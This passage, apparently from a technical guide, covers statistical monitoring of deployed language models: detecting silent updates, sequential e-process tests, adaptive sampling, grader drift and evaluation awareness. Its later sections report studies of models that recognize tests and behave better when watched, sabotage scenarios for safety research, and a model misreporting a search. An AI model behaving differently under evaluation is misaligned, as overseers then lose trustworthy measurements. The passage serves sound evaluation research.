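A very sensitive query can detect changes that no user would notice. In the log-probability study, one of the 37 suspected changes altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities, so it was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Miao and colleagues found that instructions about answer style or format led their test to reject DeepSeek Flash in 99% to 100% of audits, even though the endpoint was serving the right model. A team that cares only about reasoning ability might waste a week investigating such an alarm.

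A sensitive test can also miss serious faults. For example, a provider could shorten its model's answers at busy times without changing the first token. A fault that affects only some requests is also hard to detect. If 16% of requests went to a faulty server that always chose the same one of two tied tokens, the split between the tokens would shift from 50–50 to 58–42. Three answers would then be identical 27% of the time instead of 25%.

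Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend running cheap tests first and investigating more thoroughly if they raise an alarm. After an alarm, the team could repeat the border inputs to rule out chance, then use its remaining queries on questions about its own work. The size of the first signal is a poor guide to how urgent the investigation is, because even a trivial update can change which of the tied tokens the model outputs.

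Border inputs that reveal a real change also have to be replaced, because once an update breaks a tie, the prompt returns the same token every time and the next small update will probably go unnoticed. Border inputs from another model are no substitute. The odds that a prompt was a border input on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was one on another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if the other endpoint served a different model. The team therefore has to search again after each confirmed change, which could take another three and a half weeks of its budget. Searching at a temperature slightly above zero would find more prompts with varied answers, but each would be less sensitive to the next update.

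## Repeated testing without false alarms, and changes in the grader

With the threshold described above, a check of five border inputs raises a false alarm 1.6% of the time. If the team runs that check every day for a year, it should expect about six false alarms even if the provider never changes the model. Any test with a fixed error rate per check has this problem. If the team tests fresh answers every week at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

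*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an evaluator pools all the answers so far and keeps recalculating the p-value after each new one, they are certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing has changed.

The bias from choosing queries based on earlier answers is a separate problem, and it remains no matter how rarely the team looks at the results.

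### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the team can check after every query. It works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the team draws queries at random from a pool that the old version passed 90% of the time. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets before each query that the model will fail. A pass multiplies the wealth by 0.8, and a failure multiplies it by 2.8. The team raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

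As long as the pass rate stays at 90%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.72 + 0.28 = 1

so the expected wealth is still 1 after any number of queries. This limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the team stops betting when the wealth reaches 20, and this happens with probability A. The expected wealth is then at least 20A. Fair bets can't raise it above 1, so A is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit, which follows from a 1939 result by Jean Ville, applies however long the team watches and however often it looks.

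If the pass rate falls to 70%, ten queries will typically give seven passes and three failures, which multiply the wealth by 0.8⁷ × 2.8³, or 4.6. Twenty queries with the same proportion of failures multiply it by 21, so the team will usually detect the drop after about 20 queries.

The size of the bet determines which changes the team can catch. The multipliers 0.8 and 2.8 are ideal for a fall to 72%, because each equals the probability of an answer at a 72% pass rate divided by its probability at 90% (0.72/0.90 and 0.28/0.10). With the same bets, a fall to 80% takes about 110 queries to catch. If the pass rate only falls to 85%, the wealth tends to shrink, and the team may never notice. Smaller bets, with multipliers of 0.94 and 1.5, would catch that fall after about 245 queries. The team can change the size of its bets as it learns more, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the answer.

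It can also choose queries based on earlier answers, as long as the old version's pass rate on each query is known and the multipliers are fair. For a query with a baseline of 50%, multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 would be fair. An error in the baseline weakens the guarantee. If the true pass rate had been 88% all along, the average multiplier would be 1.04, and the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 12%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, guards against such errors by setting the bar 0.05 below the measured average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

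A late change is harder to detect because the bets usually lose while nothing is wrong. Nine passes and one failure multiply the wealth by 0.38. After ten weeks with 200 queries each, almost no wealth would be left, and the team would need about 1,300 more queries, or six and a half weeks, to detect a fall in the pass rate to 70%. Starting each week with a new wealth of 1 would bring back the original problem, because each week would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

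Zhou and colleagues avoid this by dividing the initial wealth among many possible starting times. The team could set aside 1/52 for each week of the year and raise an alarm when the stakes it has started betting add up to 20. The 5% limit would then cover the whole year. The stake for week 11 would still be intact when that week began. To reach 20 on its own, it would have to grow 1,040-fold, which takes about 46 queries at a pass rate of 70%.

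### Confidence sequences

The same kind of betting can also estimate the pass rate. The team runs a separate e-process to test each possible rate and keeps the rates whose e-process has so far stayed below 20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being dropped, so there is at least a 95% chance that all the resulting intervals contain it. This series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. The team can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, whereas an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only if the team fixes the number of queries in advance.

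This freedom makes the intervals wider. If the model passes 180 of 200 queries, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 86% to 94%. A simple confidence sequence, which weights all alternative pass rates equally, gives an interval from 81% to 96%.

A confidence sequence assumes that the pass rate stays constant, so all of its intervals should contain the same value. Two intervals that don't overlap are therefore evidence that the rate has changed.

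### Weighting answers from unevenly chosen queries

Suppose the team has a bank of 1,000 questions. The old version passed 900 of them 99% of the time and the other 100 half the time, for an average of 94.1%. The model's results on the easy questions are rarely surprising, so the team uses only 128 of its 200 queries on them and the other 72 on the hard ones. Even if the model hasn't changed, it will pass only about 81% of these queries.

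Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. The hard questions get 3.6 times as many queries as they would under uniform sampling, so each of their answers gets a weight of 1/3.6. The easy ones get 0.71 times as many, so each of their answers gets a weight of 1.4.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine the weights with predictions. Each query gives the estimate

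average prediction for the bank + (answer − prediction for this question) / (N × q)

where the answer is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, N is the number of questions and q is the chance of selecting this one. The final estimate is the average over all queries. The adaptive tests at Meta relied on predictions for the questions they skipped, and errors in those predictions could bias the score. Here the second term removes that bias, however bad the predictions are.

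The best way to divide the queries depends on p, the chance that the model passes each question. With good predictions, a question adds an amount proportional to p(1 − p)/q to the variance of the estimate. Raising q reduces this amount, but with diminishing returns. At the best division, a small increase in q would help equally on every question, and this happens when

q is proportional to √(p(1 − p))

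A question that the model passes half the time should therefore get five times as many queries as one it passes 99% of the time. Choosing by Fisher information would leave out the easy questions, but they make up 90% of the average the team wants to know.

The split of 128 and 72 follows this rule. The table gives the standard error of the estimated average, in percentage points, for 200 queries. In the last column, an update has lowered the pass rate on the easy questions to 80%, but the team still uses the old predictions.

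| Method | No change | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, plain pass rate | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Uniform sampling with predictions | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Uneven sampling with predictions | 1.0 | 3.4 |

All three methods are still right on average after the update, but uneven sampling, which was the most precise, is now the least precise. It rarely samples the questions that changed and gives each of their answers a large weight. About half of the original gain came from the predictions, which the team can also use with uniform sampling.

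### How much active sampling saves

Wu and colleagues get their predictions from a factor model, which describes each AI model by a list of abilities and each question by how much it draws on them. It resembles item response theory with several abilities. They fitted it to results from about 2,200 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested the method on about 2,200 newer ones. Early queries are chosen mainly to estimate the new model's abilities, and later ones mostly follow the square-root rule. A small share of the selection probability, typically 5%, is always spread evenly over all questions, so that no question's chance of being picked becomes too small.

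With the complete record of past results, the method was four to five times as efficient as uniform sampling. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, 1,500 chosen questions gave as narrow an interval as about 7,500 random ones. The intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, including for the newest models. The best of the simpler methods, which used only each question's past pass rate, was about twice as efficient as uniform sampling.

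With only 0.1% of the past results, the method's advantage over the simpler ones shrank to a slight one, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. For a new benchmark with no results to fit the factor model, Wu and colleagues transferred predictions from MMLU-Pro by comparing the wording of the questions, which gave at most a 1.32-fold gain over uniform sampling. The smallest budgets in the main tests were also slightly larger than the team's 200 queries a week.

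The method treats the model's answers as fixed during a run, so it would not detect an update halfway through. Its confidence interval is also valid only if the budget is set in advance. Wu and colleagues show that a simple fix, using a standard inequality that needs no large-sample approximation, gives a margin of plus or minus 157 percentage points with 1,200 queries, which is far too wide to be useful.

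Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the same factor model to build confidence sequences, so that the evaluator can stop at any time. Their active rule chooses selection probabilities that should rule out both ends of the current interval as quickly as possible. They tried it with two kinds of e-process. One bets on the weighted estimate above. The other is a likelihood ratio that compares the predicted pass probabilities with the closest set whose average equals the value being tested.

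Very uneven sampling harms the betting method because one answer to a rarely chosen question can have a very large weight. The evaluator has to keep the bets small enough that no such answer could make the wealth negative. In a test of whether the average is 0.9, the evaluator can bet up to 0.53 that the true average is higher if sampling is uniform, but only up to 0.048 if the least likely question has a twentieth of its uniform chance. With such small bets, the wealth grows slowly and the interval takes longer to narrow.

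Hsu and Shekhar saw this effect in simulations with 500 questions, even when they gave the program the true pass probabilities. The betting method needed many more queries with the active rule than with uniform sampling. The likelihood ratio was less sensitive to uneven sampling and usually needed fewer queries than betting.

In practice, the program has to predict the pass probabilities, and wrong predictions harm the likelihood ratio more because they are used directly to calculate its evidence. Hsu and Shekhar simulated five kinds of new model, some similar to the models in the historical data and others quite different. The intervals narrowed more slowly when the new model was less similar. No sampling rule was best in all five cases, and uniform sampling with the betting method was competitive in every one.

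These results are preliminary. Each average in the comparison of the five cases comes from only 16 runs. The program also checked only a grid of possible averages, and Hsu and Shekhar say this shortcut does not in general give a valid confidence sequence. Their theory assumes that each question's pass probability stays fixed, so it does not cover an update during the test.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reached a similar conclusion in a different setting. Items arrive one at a time, each with an easily obtained prediction, and the evaluator decides whether to collect the true answer. An earlier method by Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès gives half the weight to the prediction's uncertainty and half to a constant sampling rate. When Sfyraki and Wang gave all the weight to the constant rate, the intervals on a post-election survey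 became slightly narrower. On three other datasets, the intervals were about as narrow and often narrower.

They also analyzed rules that can use earlier items but not the current one. Among these rules, the best one samples at the highest constant rate that the budget allows. Li cites this as proof that sampling by uncertainty is no better than a fixed budget in the long run, but the analysis doesn't cover rules that use the current item. The evidence for those rules comes from the experiments on survey answers and ratings of politeness and wine. Sfyraki and Wang also assume that the items and answers come from a fixed distribution.

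The large savings that Wu and colleagues report probably depend on their record of thousands of models answering the same questions. The uncertainty estimates in Sfyraki and Wang's experiments were based on much less data. A team without such a record has little reason to expect much from active sampling. Uniform sampling would also protect it better against an update that makes the model fail questions the old version always passed.

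### Searching for weak spots

Testers often choose cases on hunches about where a model might fail. They then don't know the chance of selecting each case, so they can't weight the results to estimate the model's average performance. Zhou and colleagues instead test the claim that the model reaches a minimum pass rate in every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs.

Before each query, the tester picks a group using any earlier results and draws a random case from it. The tester then multiplies the wealth by the ratio of the answer's probabilities at two pass rates, as in the first example. If the claim is true, no choice of group can make the bet favorable, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds.

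In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues planted a weakness in chemistry. A tester who knew the weakness was there needed only 15 to 25 cases to reject the claim. A program that had to find the weakness needed more cases but did much better than methods that fixed their sampling plan in advance. The best version spread its wealth over possible starting times, because the program had to learn for a while before it found the weak group.

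They then tested a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. The program was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones and could show that some fell below the 83% minimum.

A second e-process tests whether the tester's strategy will find a weak spot. If the evidence suggests it won't, the model passes the audit. Testers who sampled evenly across known groups often missed the planted weak spot and passed the model. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the model unless the tester is good at finding failures.

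Zhou and colleagues assume that the answers to a given query always follow the same distribution. If the provider updates the model during the audit, rejecting the claim still shows that at least one version had a weak spot, but not whether the current version has one.

### When the grader changes

The methods so far assume that the grades are correct. Many teams have a second language model grade the answers, and its provider can update it without notice too. An update that makes the grader stricter makes the product look worse, and one that makes it more lenient can hide a real decline. Li's preprint describes a way to tell a change in the grader from a change in the product.

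A cheap grader scores every answer, and an expensive one scores a random sample to correct it. The main monitor runs a separate e-process for each combination of topic and scoring criterion, such as helpfulness on creative tasks. When Li instead ran one e-process per criterion across all topics, that version never detected a mild decline confined to one topic. Six topics and five criteria require 30 e-processes, and any of them could raise a false alarm. Each must therefore reach a wealth of 300 before it raises an alarm, which limits the total risk to 10%.

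To watch the expensive grader, Li adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with fixed human scores. The current grader scores a randomly chosen anchor after every fifth item. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the gap between grader and human is rescaled to

g = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

Before monitoring starts, the original grader scores the whole anchor set, which gives an average gap g₀. Each new score then multiplies the wealth of a second e-process by

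1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. The multipliers of 0.8 and 2.8 in the first example have the same form, with a baseline of 0.9 and a bet of 2. This wealth grows if the grader becomes stricter, and a companion process with a minus sign catches a more lenient one. Since the anchor answers never change, a worse product can't affect them.

When the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors have not, a change in the grader may still be the cause, because the anchors may need more time to react. Li therefore waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window. Li attributes the alarm to the grader if the anchors also raise one before the window closes, and to the product otherwise.

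Li tested this on 1,498 answers from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries of online posts, with human ratings for both. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The anchor set had 200 answers, and the expensive grader scored 30% of the items.

The first real change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The monitor detected this silent update in 60 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never wrongly reported a change in the product. Li's comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 97% on the assistant answers, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. All 60 runs replayed the same update with different random draws, so they don't show how often the method would detect other updates. The main monitor also reacts only to falling scores, so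 a more lenient grader was unlikely to trigger a false alarm about the product.

For the second change, which was a harder test, Li kept the same grader but gave it a stricter scoring prompt. This lowered most scores and also set off the main monitor. The table shows in how many of 120 runs the method correctly attributed the change to the grader.

| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
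|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| 150 items | 102 | 119 |
| 300 items | 110 | 120 |

The abstract gives the last result as 240 out of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 runs. In half of those, the product had also become worse, and Li still counts "grader" as the correct verdict because the main monitor's evidence is unreliable once the grader has changed. A team that gets this verdict therefore still has to find out whether its product has declined.

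Li also tried a common alternative on the same anchor scores, a z-test at the 5% level repeated after every new score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams for the assistant answers and 67% for the summaries, compared with 3% for the e-process on both. An older change detector, Page–Hinkley, had few false alarms after Li calibrated it on 60 unchanged streams, but it caught the lenient update in only 8% of runs on the assistant answers and 40% on the summaries.

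### What the anchors can miss

The anchors have to reveal a change in the grader before the main monitor fires, or the team will attribute that change to the product. Li showed this with an artificial drop of 0.25 in the grader's scores on the assistant answers. With 200 anchors and a new anchor score after every fifth item, the median delay was 120 items, and the method never attributed the drop to the product when only the grader had changed. With 50 anchors and a new score after every twentieth item, the median delay rose to 420 items. The main monitor then usually fired first, and the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

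Making the main monitor more sensitive therefore requires more anchor scores or a longer guard window. More scores cost money, and a longer window delays the verdict on a real decline in the product. The setup with 200 anchors cost about 64% as much as having the expensive grader score every item. A cheaper setup cost 21% as much but missed most declines. The 200-anchor setup caught 56 of 60 declines in the summaries but only 41 of 60 in the assistant answers.

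The anchor process tracks only average gaps, so it can miss a grader that becomes stricter on some answers and more lenient on others. When Gemini 3.5 Flash became the grader, 30% of the correctness scores for the assistant answers changed, but their average moved by only 0.008. A change limited to one topic is also hard to detect, because the anchors for all topics share one set of e-processes. If the team's standards change, the old human scores become outdated, and the process may flag a problem with the grader when the team should be re-scoring the anchor set.

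On the assistant answers, detecting the lenient update to the grader took a median of 498 items, of which only about 100 were anchors. At 200 queries a week, a team that copied Li's schedule would have needed about two and a half weeks to notice the update. Scoring an anchor doesn't use the model under test, so the team could instead have the grader score all 200 anchors before each weekly run and compare every score with the previous one for the same answer.

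If the grader has changed, the team can use the new one to rescore the stored answers from earlier runs. Both versions of the product then have scores from the same grader, so the team can compare them.

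## When the model reacts to being tested

The methods so far assume that asking a model a question doesn't affect its later answers. This assumption can fail in three ways. Within a conversation, earlier questions become part of what the model reads before it answers the next one. Between runs, test questions can get into the data the provider uses to train a new version. The model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it does with ordinary users.

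### Earlier questions in the same conversation

A language model reads the whole conversation before each answer, so a question asked tenth is a different query from the same question asked alone. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the effect of earlier turns on two models that take spoken input, MOSS and MiMo, using 3,000 questions about recordings. When the earlier turns contained competing information instead of neutral material, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7% for MOSS and from 48.2% to 39.7% for MiMo. Another experiment kept the number of turns at nine but had some of them support a particular wrong answer. The models' errors shifted toward that answer, so conversation length alone can't explain them.

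The competing turns were included to interfere, so a series of unrelated test questions would probably do less harm, though ten variants of one puzzle might do just as much harm.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests whether the content of an earlier conversation affects accuracy or merely its presence. It asks the same final question under four conditions, including no earlier conversation, a neutral exchange and the full history. If the neutral exchange lowers accuracy as much as the full history does, the content is not the cause. *LLM Task Interference* (2024) instead lengthens an unrelated history step by step and compares accuracy with and without it on the same questions.

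Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable because they choose each question based on how well the model has done so far. If all the questions share one conversation, a better version will have seen harder questions by the tenth one than a worse version, so the effect of the earlier questions gets mixed up with ability. The answers also stop being independent, so the usual standard error is wrong.

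The simplest remedy is to ask each question in a fresh session. If the product has memory, the team also has to turn it off. But fresh sessions can't test behavior that appears only late in a conversation, such as the Claude Code bug that occurred only in idle sessions.

For long sessions, the team can put the questions in a random order, which turns a consistent order effect into noise. A crossover design, in which half the sessions start with one type of task and half with the other, removes the effect more efficiently. Suppose the model gets 80% of coding tasks and 70% of data-analysis tasks right when each comes first, and loses 6 points on whichever comes second. If coding always came first, the measured gap would be 16 points (80 against 64) instead of 10. In a crossover design, the sessions that start with analysis would show a gap of 4 points (74 against 70), and the two halves would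 average to the correct 10.

This works only if coming second lowers scores on both kinds of task by the same amount. If coding lost only 2 points in second place, the two gaps would be 16 and 8, and the average would be 12. The team can check by comparing only the tasks that came first, although this uses half the data. If the team has a programming interface that can resend a stored conversation, it can avoid the problem by asking each question in a separate copy of the same history.

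### When test questions become training data

A fresh session doesn't erase the provider's records. If the provider trains on stored conversations, it may train the next version on this month's test questions. At present that takes a training cycle, but a model that learned from use could learn from the questions before the next weekly run.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if models learned from use, their evaluations would go out of date. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it. It may also pick up hacking techniques from conversations with security researchers. After six months, the safety report no longer describes the assistant accurately.

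Continuous testing would make the test queries part of what the model learns from. The model might learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe, or to be more cautious whenever a conversation looks like a test. Systems that learn this way hardly exist yet, and the essay contains no measurements or estimates of how long an evaluation would stay valid. Its proposed remedies include limiting how far a deployed model may move from its tested state, automatically retesting it beyond that limit, and logging what it has learned. The essay acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

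### Spreading the questions over the bank

Always choosing the most informative items increases the damage from a leak. Suppose the team has a bank of 500 items and asks 50 in each of 20 runs, while the model's ability stays about the same. A program that picks the most informative items may choose the same 50 every time, so each of them would be asked 20 times. Random choice would ask each item in the bank twice on average.

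Human testing has the same problem, because examinees memorize and share questions. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) adds that the unused items are wasted. Psychometricians track each item's exposure rate, which *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) defines as the number of times the test uses the item divided by the number of examinees. In the example, the exposure rate is 100% for 50 items and zero for the rest.

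*Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) divides the ways of controlling exposure into those that add randomness to the choice of items and those that give each item its own limit. The Sympson–Hetter method, from 1985, sets a limit by passing each selected item through a random filter. If the filter lets an item through 20% of the time, one that would have appeared in all 20 runs appears in about four. The *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) warns that the method may do little to increase the use of neglected items.

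Another approach, the a-stratified method, uses items with low discrimination early in the test and saves the most discriminating ones for later. This makes sense for a new examinee, whose ability is unknown, but less sense for a model the team tested last week.

Adding a little randomness may not help much. ATLAS, the adaptive test described earlier, picks each item at random from the five most informative. If the ability estimate stayed fixed, 50 such picks would all come from the top 54 items. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) adds more randomness by drawing a new random pool of items and selecting only from that pool. The team could draw 100 of its 500 items for each run and ask the best 50 of those, which would keep every item's exposure rate at or below 20%.

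The table shows how much worse this would make the evaluation if the items' difficulties were spread evenly from −3 to 3, every item had a discrimination of 1, and the model's ability was 0.

| How the program picks 50 items | Average uses of a well-matched item in 20 runs | Standard error per run |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative of all 500 | 20 | 0.28 |
| Most informative of a random 100 | 4 | 0.31 |
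| At random | 2 | 0.36 |

The random pool cuts repetition by four fifths and makes the estimate only slightly less precise. The estimate would lose more precision if a few items had much higher discrimination than the rest.

Exposure control assumes that the risk of a leak grows each time an item is used. This is plausible for people, who remember only some of what they see, but a provider can record every query the first time. After 20 runs of 50 randomly chosen items, the team would have used about 440 of its 500 items at least once. If a single use is enough to leak an item, random choice protects the team only slightly better than using the same 50 every time.

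Rotation works better for a while. With ten separate sets of 50, the team can go ten runs without repeating an item, but then it needs new items, each of which must be calibrated. Keeping items private prevents leaks through the public web, but the provider still sees every item the team sends, so the team also needs an agreement that the provider won't train on its queries. Rotation also removes the repeated items that paired comparisons and linking depend on. The team could repeat a small set and rotate the rest, using the rotated items to help spot leaks in the repeated ones.

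### How often models recognize a test

Even a question that no model has seen can look like a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Some of the tests were private, so familiarity can't explain the result. The format often made it clear that they were tests, for example when a prompt read like an exam question or asked for a file called solution.py.

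Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They measure it by asking the model afterwards, by counting how often it mentions a test unprompted, or by reading its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). These methods can produce very different results.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models about 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each model, they selected up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed models, the newest release scored highest.

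These scores depend on how the researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. The model that wrote a real transcript also accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. The researchers treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would recognize unprompted, but this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

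Counting a model's unprompted mentions of being tested gives a lower limit on how often it suspects a test, because it can suspect one without saying so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran scenarios at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model worked as a research assistant and had chances to sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet the Opus model was slightly better at identifying the tests when asked.

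The two measures moved even further apart in the next release. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's results, which Anthropic published in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of tests that the model identified when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A team that counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the new version was less aware of tests.

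Awareness can also change within one training run. In an experiment that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025, the rate at which a model mentioned evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 describes an increase from 20% to 80%.

Other tests produce few mentions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the mention rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, so a rate measured on one set of queries is weak evidence of the rate on another.

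### A change in recognition can look like a change in behavior

Recognizing a test distorts the result only if the model acts on it. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence that models do. It measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the test with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models. These models were told about the test, though, which is different from noticing it themselves. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI and Apollo experiment, removing the model's awareness of the test reliably increased its misbehavior.

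Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but in only 1% of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes a share r of the tests, the team will measure a rate of

r × 1% + (1 − r) × 10%

If the recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, as it did during OpenAI's training run, the measured rate would fall from 9.8% to 8.1%. The model would seem to have improved even though its behavior toward users had not changed. With the institute's figures for the two Opus models, the measured rate would fall from 8.9% to 5.9%.

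A larger sample makes this mistake more convincing. With about 4,600 queries to each version, the team would usually find the fall from 9.8% to 8.1% statistically significant. Pairing the questions and using an e-process would not prevent the mistake, because the model's behavior on the test really has changed.

If the model recognizes nearly every test, its behavior in ordinary use can change a lot while the measured rate barely moves. At 99% recognition, the measured rate is 1.1%. If misbehavior in ordinary use then doubled to 20%, the measured rate would rise only to 1.2%. A steady recognition rate therefore makes versions easier to compare only if enough tests go unrecognized to reveal such a change.

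Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognizes a simulation may also behave worse in it, because it expects no real consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. The less realistic tests may therefore have caused some of the sabotage they measured. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which artificially changing models' awareness of a test changed their safety behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models, so the team can't apply a standard correction to its results.

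Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, looked for such a distortion and found none. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on harmful advice and asked them about matters such as accepting human oversight. Their answers drifted as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. Kaplan doesn't rule out an effect, and larger models may be better at recognizing tests.

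### When the provider recognizes the auditor

A provider could also give auditors different answers from those it gives its customers, whether or not the model recognizes that it is being tested. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) call this audit manipulation in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. They study a regulator that checks whether a platform's decisions are fair, and show that a regulator relying on public data is easy to fool. Private knowledge of the right answers can help the regulator detect manipulation, since a platform that alters its answers to look fair may also make them less accurate. Using two standard datasets, they calculate how much unfairness a platform could still hide before the regulator noticed.

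*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes the problem as a game in which the platform shows the auditor a fair model and later switches to a more accurate but possibly unfair one. An existing method chooses queries that limit such a switch, but it had been demonstrated only with linear models on small datasets. The paper concludes that practical methods are still an open question. They would be harder to develop for language models, whose answers vary even without manipulation.

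A partial check is to send the same queries from a known auditor's account and an ordinary customer's account, then compare the answers with model equality testing. A significant difference would show that the accounts get different service, though routing could be an innocent cause. If the test finds no difference, the provider could still be treating test-like queries differently on every account.

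### Informative queries and realistic ones

The model and the provider are both less likely to recognize a query as a test if it resembles real use. But the most informative queries are often unusual. Border inputs are random-looking prompts that no customer would send, and customers' work rarely gives a model the chance to sabotage safety research.

Souly and colleagues considered the realism of the setting separately from the realism of the task. They built a close imitation of Claude Code, with its system prompt and tools, and used it to rerun ordinary tasks from their institute's work. When models had to say which of two transcripts came from an evaluation, even the best was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the task offered an opportunity for sabotage, all the models judged the transcripts more test-like than real ones, so a more realistic setting can't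 hide a suspicious task. The researchers add that this matters less if the same task would also arouse suspicion in real use.

Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures, GPT-5.2's awareness of evaluation in these simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use. In traditional alignment tests, the model mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning at least 67 times as often as in real use.

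They used such simulations to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. Among behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was more accurate than the simulations for nine of 20 behaviors. The worst error concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

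Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because agents' tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a trial with OpenAI's internal coding agent, another language model simulated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated transcripts for real ones 49.5% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

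Realistic queries are also inefficient for finding rare behavior. At 35.2 cases per 100,000, the team would expect to see the calculator trick once in about 2,800 queries, or 14 weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where misbehavior is more likely and then correcting for the oversampling, as in inverse-probability weighting. That would help if the team could predict which conversations those are, and if they didn't look more like tests.

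Outside evaluators usually can't access a provider's records, so Williams and colleagues also used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. The team could do something similar with its own past requests, which at least represent the work it cares about. It would have to remove personal information first and decide how to grade responses that have no reference answer.

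A new version may also notice that the earlier replies in a replayed conversation are not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models could tell better than chance when someone had inserted or edited earlier replies in their name. The team can avoid this by replaying only first messages, but then its tests leave out long conversations.

Drawing these requests at random makes the choice harder to predict and gives the team a fair sample of its work. But random selection doesn't make a benchmark question look any less like an exam question.

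### Measuring recognition alongside behavior

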